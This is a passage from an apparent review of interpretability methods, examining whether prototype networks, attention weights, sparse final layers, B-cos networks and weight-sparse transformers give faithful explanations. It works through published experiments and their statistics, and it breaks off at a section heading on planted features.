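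The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation still showed one bird's head next to another. A more accurate attribution map would not necessarily have exposed this, because the traces are on the head too. Compressing randomly chosen photographs during training made the scores more stable but did not fully solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are most concerned about medical images, where people are less likely to notice a strange match than in photographs of birds.

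In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT to recognise 200 bird species. ProtoViT is a newer prototype network built on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. They then replaced its prototypes, which were stored bird patches, with the most similar patches from photographs of cars, by the network's own measure. Finally, they adjusted the last layer and tested the model on birds again.

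| Underlying network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

In one case the model identified a bird called a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. This can happen because the network computes with the prototype's latent vector and never uses the picture attached to it. If a patch of a car has nearly the same vector as a patch of a bird, swapping them changes the predictions very little, even though the user sees a car instead of a bird.

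The model may match an eye to a headlight because both are round and shiny. Baniecki and Biecek offer similar readings, such as black wings matched to black car doors, but warn that these are only guesses about what the model has learned. Someone who expects a resemblance will usually find one, whether the prototypes show cars or birds.

The experiment shows, without relying on any attribution map, that high accuracy is no evidence that a prototype's picture represents what the network matches. It doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are misleading, because Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the model and deliberately chose the closest car patches. When they instead used cars for the prototypes during normal training, accuracy was only 69 to 77%. Some designs, such as PIP-Net, are also immune to this manipulation because they never tie their prototypes to particular training patches.

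### What the user does not see

Even if the pictures and the similarities are correct, a short explanation can leave out what decided the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an invented model that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photo | Similarity, second photo |
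|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In the first photograph the weighted sums are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model predicts a royal penguin. In the second they are 137 and 115, so it predicts an emperor. The royal beak prototype is the best match in both photographs, so an explanation that shows only the best match would be the same for both, even though the predictions differ. The full sum would show the difference, but ProtoPNet's bird model stores 2,000 prototypes, and a user who sees only the top few cannot check the sum.

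### What people's approval measures

One possible check on the network's matches is to ask people whether they look right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 such studies with 950 participants recruited online, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heatmaps. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

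These figures mean that approval is a weak signal even of accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, a participant's acceptance raises the probability that a given prediction is right to

0.8 × 0.732 / (0.8 × 0.732 + 0.2 × 0.536) = 0.85

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations carried some information about the answer. However, the researchers used only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

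Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The p-values suggest that each of these two correlations rests on only about ten data points, so the studies could easily have missed a real relationship. Participants also compared the regions inside drawn rectangles. If the rectangles were in the wrong place, the ratings could differ from the model's scores even if people and the model judged similarity in the same way.

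*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's questions, arguing that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also says that HIVE hid the similarity values and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies, and they acknowledge that each study had only 50 participants and that bird experts might respond differently.

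Studies with better questions and expert participants would measure plausibility more accurately, but they would still not measure faithfulness. An ornithologist looking at Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed photographs would see two heads of the same species and rightly say that they look alike. The ornithologist would give the same answer whether the network had matched the plumage or the compression, because they are judging the birds and cannot see which of the two produced the score.

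## What did the dispute over attention weights settle?

Many language models have a built-in explanation in their *attention layers*, which give every word in a text a weight. Researchers often display these weights as a heatmap to explain the model's output. In 2019 researchers began to dispute whether such explanations are faithful, and the dispute soon shifted to the attribution methods used to check them.

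In the models at the centre of the dispute, an encoder turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ, called its hidden state. The attention layer scores the hidden states and converts the scores into *attention weights* αₜ, which are positive and add up to 1. The rest of the model receives only the weighted sum:

summary = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

An attention-based film-review classifier multiplies the hidden state for each word by a weight, so nobody has to reconstruct the weights afterwards. But the usual encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state for "waste" can carry information from any other word. The classifier can therefore put most of the weight on "waste" even if it rated the review negative because of other words.

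### Attention compared with gradients

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one based on leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output changes when a single word is deleted. They measured the match with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

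The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For contrast, the researchers trained an averaging model, whose encoder processes each word on its own. The ranges in the table cover the two classes in each dataset.

| Texts | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
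| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes) | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.44 |

Jain and Wallace suspected that the mixing of words in the recurrent encoder was to blame for the low correlations. Part of the difference between the models, however, comes from how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so the gradient measures how the output would respond to a slight change in a word if the model went on paying it the same attention. In the averaging model, this gives

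gradient score of word t = αₜ × (effect of word t on the output through hₜ, per unit of attention)

The attention weight is a factor in the score, so some correlation follows from the algebra. Leave-one-out scores avoid this because the model recomputes its attention after each deletion. Their correlation with attention was also much higher in the averaging model, by about 0.375 on average, so the encoder seems to matter.

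Jain and Wallace wrote that gradients and leave-one-out scores should not count as ground truth. They argued that these two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by 0.2 or more on average. But both measure how the output responds to a change in a word. They might agree for that reason, while attention weights describe something else.

### Changing the weights

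Jain and Wallace's other experiment doesn't need an attribution method. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative review, which the model had given a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In that review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was". Attention mattered more when the model detected diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

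Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offered an explanation for such results. If the hidden states are nearly identical, changing the attention weights barely changes their weighted sum. They measured this similarity with *conicity*, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean. It was 0.69 for a recurrent model on film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

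Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiment with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace altered the weights independently of those parameters and separately for each text. Because the average film review has 179 words and the model produces only one score, many different weightings can be expected to give the same score. The existence of another explanation also does not make the original one false.

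Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to reproduce the original model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Models can therefore make almost the same predictions with very different attention, but this is harder to achieve than the earlier experiment suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks hardly need attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they excluded that dataset as a test of whether attention explains anything.

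Finally, they supplied different attention weights to a simple model that processes each word alone, and trained it on film reviews:

| Weights supplied to the simple model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words help to predict the label. But this is information about the task, and the recurrent network may not use the words in the same way. The bottom row has a similar limitation, since weights can be faithful to the model that produced them and still guide another model poorly.

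Neither experiment settles whether attention weights are faithful explanations. Jain and Wallace kept the trained model but replaced its attention weights with ones it might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a new model that produced different weights itself, but two networks with the same predictions may compute them differently.

### Which hidden states change the decision?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test that covered only the link from hidden states to output. They set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. Removing only the highest weight usually didn't change the decision, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences.

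They repeated the removals in other orders, including one ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order was quicker at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

This comparison isn't circular, because Serrano and Smith judged both rankings by whether the decision changed, without assuming the gradient ranking was correct. If any ranking, even a random one, finds a smaller set of hidden states that changes the decision, the attention ranking has not found the smallest set. The test does favour gradients in one respect, because a gradient shows whether a hidden state supports or opposes the decision, while an attention weight is always positive. A model might give a high weight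 to the one kind sentence in a hostile review, and removing that sentence would only strengthen the negative verdict. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any class, which their test does not measure.

### Agreement as evaluation

Other researchers adopted the correlation test and cited higher correlations as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues named this practice *agreement as evaluation* and argued against it. They expanded the argument in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

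Neely and colleagues compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for a text with its activations for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, the first by building on Integrated Gradients and the second on DeepLIFT. The researchers applied all the methods to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models). A transformer has many attention layers, which they combined into one score per word. The table shows the average τ on film reviews.

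| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |

LIME and DeepLIFT put only about 53% of word pairs in the same order on DistilBERT, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The two pairs of methods that agreed fairly well share most of their calculation. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate the same quantity in different ways, and they hardly agreed. Agreement here seems to reflect similar calculations more than a shared finding about the model. Neely and colleagues left the closely related pairs out of their averages for this reason.

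Those averages, taken over five datasets, also undermine the case against attention. On DistilBERT, the attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention. If agreement were the standard, attention would do slightly better than the methods used to check it.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, replied that Kendall's τ is the wrong measure. In their example, two methods explain why a classifier rates "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80), but they rank the other six words in opposite orders, with scores between 0.01 and 0.06. The methods order 6 of the 21 word pairs the same way and 15 the opposite way, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

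The objection is sound, and Neely and colleagues had noticed something similar in one of their examples, where most methods highlighted the same word although the average τ was 0.01. But changing the measure does not remove the pattern. For DistilBERT on film reviews, Jukić and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, but only 0.27 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

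The choice of measure also affects the original finding about attention. Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients in an ordinary recurrent model on film reviews. Jain and Wallace had reported a Kendall's τ of 0.37 for a similar model on the same collection. Depending on which paper they read, a reader could conclude that attention and gradients largely agree or that they largely don't.

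Jukić and colleagues also hold that a trained model can have only one ranking of its inputs by importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, since each ranking may capture only part of the model's behaviour. Their doubt seems justified, because "important" can mean several things even for a simple formula. Agreement or disagreement between two methods therefore doesn't prove either one right or wrong.

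### Models modified to agree

The problem grows when researchers modify a model and cite its higher correlation as evidence of success. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity to the training objective, so that training pushed the hidden states apart:

objective = prediction error + λ × conicity

On film reviews, this lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. On Yelp reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79. Mohankumar and colleagues presented this rise as one sign that attention had become more faithful.

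They did not train the model to match the gradients, and their method addresses a real cause of trouble. The higher correlation still does not show whether attention, the gradients or both now describe the model better. It also is not evidence about the original model, because the modified one is a different network. Training directly for a high correlation could raise it without making either explanation more faithful. Similarly, training concept models on the Grad-CAM formula improved their maps far more than their reliance on the right region.

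Their other tests are stronger evidence. On several datasets, removing hidden states in descending order of attention changed the modified model's decision much sooner than the original's. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the modified model's output more than the original's, but this follows almost directly from making the hidden states less similar.

Jukić and colleagues found that the same penalty made attribution methods agree more with each other. On a question-classification task, the average Pearson correlation between methods in a BiLSTM rose from 0.52 to 0.98. They suggest that entangled hidden states had caused both the disagreement and the unfaithful attention. They may well be right, because a model in which each hidden state mainly reflects its own word is closer to a weighted sum, and good attribution methods should agree on a weighted sum. To confirm this, someone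 would have to show that the scores had also become better at predicting the model's behaviour.

### Can people decide instead?

The remedy Neely and colleagues recommended in 2021 was diagnostic tests of each method's properties. In 2022 they suggested that people should judge whether explanations "align with human intuition" for the use in question, possibly together with such tests.

Human judgement can't replace agreement as a test of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. Mohankumar and colleagues asked 15 computer science graduates to compare heatmaps from the original and modified models. On Yelp reviews, they preferred the modified model's 72.3% of the time. A likely reason is that the original model gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the text, while the modified model gave punctuation 3.1%.

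Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the original model's hidden states summarise the whole context. If so, the hidden state at a full stop could hold the gist of the sentence before it, and a heatmap that highlights the full stop could correctly show where the model gets its information. People would still reject the heatmap, since it looks absurd as a measure of the full stop's own importance. They would be right to reject it if they wanted to know which words mattered.

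Wiegreffe and Pinter had already concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Human judgement is suitable for assessing plausibility. For faithfulness, Neely and colleagues' plan for future work is more promising than their remedy, because it would use artificial data for which only one ranking can be correct.

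### Attention in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early experiments used recurrent models, which transformers have since largely replaced. A transformer computes many sets of attention weights side by side, each from a component called a *head*. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that averaging over the heads is unreliable, but they found a way to make use of the weights. They delete random parts of the input text, measure how the probability of the model's response changes, and learn from this how far to rely on each head:

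influence of a passage = sum over heads of (learned coefficient × attention to the passage)

After this training, the method needs no further deletions for a new text, and its scores were about as good as those of methods that make many deletions every time. Attention can therefore be used to estimate influence, but only after calibration against measured effects, and the usual doubts about deletion tests also apply to that calibration. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using the attention of every head to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to a region.

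In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% to see whether this would help the models use earlier context. It made no difference in two models, seemed to harm a third and had mixed effects in a fourth. They conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all heads equally, which could hide the effect of a few important ones.

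Researchers still use attention descriptively. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) measured how much attention ten language models placed on a false claim in a question. All ten placed more attention on it on average when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This correlation is a useful clue to where the errors arise, but it cannot on its own show that attention to the claim caused them.

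*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) also still makes the original claim that attention explains by design. It trains models to keep their attention within blocks of related text, and maintains that "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". The weights are part of the mechanism, as they were in 2019, but a block's hidden states may already contain information from outside the block, and the weights do not show what the model does with that information.

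## Does a sparse final layer or an exact built-in attribution avoid the problem?

Attention weights leave it unclear what the hidden states contain and what the rest of the model does with them. A sparse final layer removes the second uncertainty, because only a weighted sum follows the features, and that sum uses few enough features for a person to inspect each one. B-cos networks go further, since their output can be written as an exact sum over pixels.

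### What people can read from a sparse head

Wong and colleagues rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one, then fit the sparse final layer with the elastic net at a series of decreasing penalties. This gives a range of classifiers, from one that uses no features to one that uses them all. They pick the sparsest classifier whose accuracy is within 5% of the best.

They first checked whether a short list of features accounts for the predictions. The table shows ImageNet accuracy when the final layer can use only some of its features.

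| Final layer | All features | Ten highest-weighted | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

A list of the top ten features describes the sparse layer well but the dense layer badly. On film-review sentences, removing the dense layer's top five features reduced its accuracy only from 91.5% to 91.3%.

That result covers the link from features to output. The features themselves still have to be interpreted with LIME and feature visualisation. For text, LIME gives a cloud of the words that activate a feature. Feature visualisation synthesises pictures, but those from standard networks are often hard to read, so the paper mainly shows ones from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input.

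In a test of whether these descriptions help, online annotators saw five features that the model used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, against 33.3% for guessing. They could not rely on what they knew about the class, so the pictures and weights must have carried information about the model's behaviour. But a picture of feathers would help someone pick out a quill even if the feature responded to something that usually appears alongside feathers.

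Changing the input is a more direct test. Wong and colleagues replaced a word that activated a feature positively with one from the same feature's negative word cloud, such as "likable" with "irritating". The swap flipped the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Any good classifier should react to such a swap, so only the difference between the layers is evidence for the word clouds.

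A less obvious prediction came from a model that other researchers had trained not to treat the names of identity groups as signs of a toxic comment. The word clouds suggested that the model now used these names as evidence against toxicity. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to comments that the sparse model had correctly classified as toxic, its prediction changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original model, with its dense layer, classified the same edited comments as non-toxic 62.2% of the time. This is good evidence for the word clouds' description, because there is otherwise little reason to expect the word to make an insult less toxic.

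They also found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors. This shows that the feature caused those errors, but not what in the photograph activated it. Annotators who saw a visualisation of the top feature for the wrongly predicted class judged it present in the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. Their agreement makes the visualisation plausible but doesn't establish what the feature detects.

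### Networks whose contributions add up

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change every layer of an image classifier instead of just the last. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results, which equals

‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, such as 2, while keeping its sign:

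output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign of cos(x, w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ × (w · x)

In the last expression, the cosine factor can count as part of the weights. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives one matrix for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x)x

For a given class, input i contributes its matrix entry times xᵢ, and these contributions sum exactly to the class score.

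The exponent also affects what the network learns. A neuron reaches its maximum output, ‖x‖, only when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training the network to give high scores to the correct class therefore aligns the weights with patterns typical of that class, and the resulting maps often resemble the object. Böhle and colleagues note that an ordinary piecewise-linear network also has an exact linear summary for each image, but people usually can't interpret it.

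They evaluated the maps with a *grid pointing game*, arranging nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the photograph of that class. Over 500 grids, the built-in maps scored close to the maximum and beat all the post-hoc methods applied to the same networks. Three of the four ImageNet architectures lost between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy when converted to B-cos, and the fourth gained 0.6. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the design to transformers in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*.

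The game has a known answer as long as the network finds evidence for each class only in that class's photograph. It doesn't test whether the map highlights the right part of the photograph. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) showed that the score can also change when the predictions don't. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class shifts all the class scores by the same amount, which cancels out when the network converts them to probabilities. The two versions of the network made identical predictions, but their relevance-propagation maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

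Each of those maps may correctly describe its own class score, but the score includes an arbitrary shift shared by all classes. Böhle and colleagues trained their networks with binary cross-entropy, which is calculated separately for each class and so penalises such shifts. Gairola and colleagues found that this loss improves the localisation of B-cos maps too. Researchers usually train ordinary networks with a loss that the shift doesn't affect, so part of the original advantage over those networks may come from the loss.

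### One output, many exact sums

An exact sum doesn't determine a unique attribution. For example, if y = x₁x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then y = 6. Treating x₂ as the weight on x₁ gives contributions of (6, 0), treating x₁ as the weight on x₂ gives (0, 6), and an even split gives (3, 3). All three sum to 6 and have the form W(x)x. But setting either input to zero lowers y by 6, so the two removal effects add up to 12, and no attribution that sums to 6 can match both.

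The same thing happens inside a B-cos network. For a neuron with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1), the input's length is √2 and its cosine with the weights is 1/√2, so the output is √2 × (1/√2)² ≈ 0.707.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.061 | −0.354 | 0.707 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 0.707 | −0.293 | 0.414 |

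The B-cos contribution of x₂ is zero because its weight is zero. But x₂ turns the input away from the weight vector, which lowers the cosine, so removing x₂ raises the output from 0.707 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a negative score, and its scores add up to the output as exactly as the B-cos contributions do.

The choice to hold the cosine factors fixed singles out the B-cos decomposition. This choice is convenient because it lets the layers multiply together into one matrix, which training makes readable, but that convenience is not a causal reason for it. The contributions would predict the effect of deleting a pixel if every cosine stayed at its original value, but in the real network the cosines change with the pixels.

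Exactness is also not unique to models that are interpretable by design. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applied a similar procedure to ordinary language models that had not been trained to be interpretable, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He held fixed the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function, and wrote the model's final output vector as a sum of matrices times the input word vectors. At full numerical precision, the relative error was about one in a million. Each sum holds only for the exact text for which he computed it.

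### Exact sums over concepts

A B-cos map shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, add concepts by inserting a *sparse autoencoder* into a B-cos network. This component rewrites the activations at each location as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, in this case 8, 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only the rewritten version, so every prediction passes through the dictionary entries, which serve as concepts. Two sums are then exact:

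class score = sum of concept contributions

concept activation = sum of pixel contributions

FaCT therefore covers the step from image to concept, which concept bottleneck models leave to an opaque network. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But both sums hold the cosines fixed, so they may still give the wrong effect for a change to a concept or a pixel.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting concepts in order of contribution. The class score and the overall accuracy fell faster than with rankings from other importance measures, such as gradients. The exact sum didn't guarantee this result, so it is evidence that the contributions track causal effects better than the alternatives. At one middle layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contribute to every decision, so removing them may simply have produced activations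 unlike any in training. FaCT's ranking still did better when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion.

The FaCT paper measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images, using features from DINOv2, a separate vision network. It averages these features over the regions that the concept's map highlights and compares the averages across images. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 and the channels of an ordinary B-cos network scored 0.09, after subtracting the score of a random map. The measure assumes the map correctly locates the concept, so it can't show that the map is right.

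In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than B-cos channels. Adding the maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. But the plotted comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when another group rates the same concepts. An automatic tool names the concepts in a separate, post-hoc step. It labelled one concept "balls" and another "jerseys", but it labelled a concept that seems to respond to limbs "flexible".

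### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a whole language model readable by removing most of its connections. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The built-in explanation is a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that performs a task.

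They extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code about equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One component detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

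Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged it. Gao and colleagues also used the circuit for a bracket-closing task to predict a new failure. That circuit measures a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete model began closing long nested lists with too few brackets, as predicted. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests the mechanism is common but also means the failure alone can't confirm this particular circuit.

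Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows how badly this test can fail. He trained similar models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, although he set the removed components to zero instead of their averages. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one, and found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 components.

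In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only pairs with one male and one female name, where choosing the gender opposite to the second name's also gives the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the complete model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so they were using a different rule from the model's. Some components also responded to different things before and after pruning.

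Pruning searches for components that perform well once the others are removed, so their good performance afterwards is not independent evidence. Drori criticizes the pruning procedure but doesn't conclude that sparse training fails.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning and test one weight at a time. They remove a weight, find the words whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies:

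recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where its rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. A weight passes if restoring it where its rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

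| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Without the new text, even Pythia would appear to have many interpretable weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity seems to help a lot, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Even a reliable rule only describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The sparse models are also small, and Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

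### An eight-billion-parameter model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents a much larger model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. On standard benchmarks it comes within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. It inserts a layer of concepts just before the output, and the score of each possible next word is

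word score = sum of concept contributions + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts don't account for. If a word's score is 10 and the concepts contribute 0.5, the residual is 9.5. The sum is exact, but the concepts explain almost none of the score. Guide Labs therefore penalises the residual during training and measures how much of the prediction comes from the concepts. That share grew with the amount of computation used in training.

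Steerling's concepts are part of its computation. Its last step is a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution predicts exactly how an output word's score responds to a change in that concept's value, as the paper's definition of faithfulness requires. To attribute an output to input words, Guide Labs masks each word and measures the effect. Steerling was trained to fill in masked words, so masked inputs resemble its training data. This answers one of the main objections to deletion tests, although masking one word at a time can still miss words that duplicate each other.

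To count a model as inherently interpretable, the paper also requires that its concepts account for enough of the output and have accurate names. An exact sum can't establish that the names are accurate. In the paper's example, a variable named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The variable's contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing it, so the contribution could be causally faithful even though the name is misleading.

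The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs built with language models before training Steerling. A human study tested whether the names make sense to people, and a language model scored how well the labels fit passages of text, with 2 out of 5 counting as a success. These checks assess the library and the training labels. Testing whether the "sports" variable also encodes gender would require varying gender in the text while keeping the sport the same, and seeing whether the variable changes.

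## Can planted features supply the ground truth?

Finding out whether a "sports" variable also encodes gender requires control over the data, which also lets an experimenter decide which feature predicts the label. In the simplest version, the experimenter stamps a small mark on every photograph of one class, trains a network and checks whether an attribution map highlights the mark. This *planted feature* belongs to the data ground truth because it predicts the label by construction, but it belongs to the model ground truth only if the trained network uses it. If the two classes are different bird species, for example, the network may recognise the birds and ignore the mark, in which case a map that doesn't highlight the mark is correct.

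### Planted but unused

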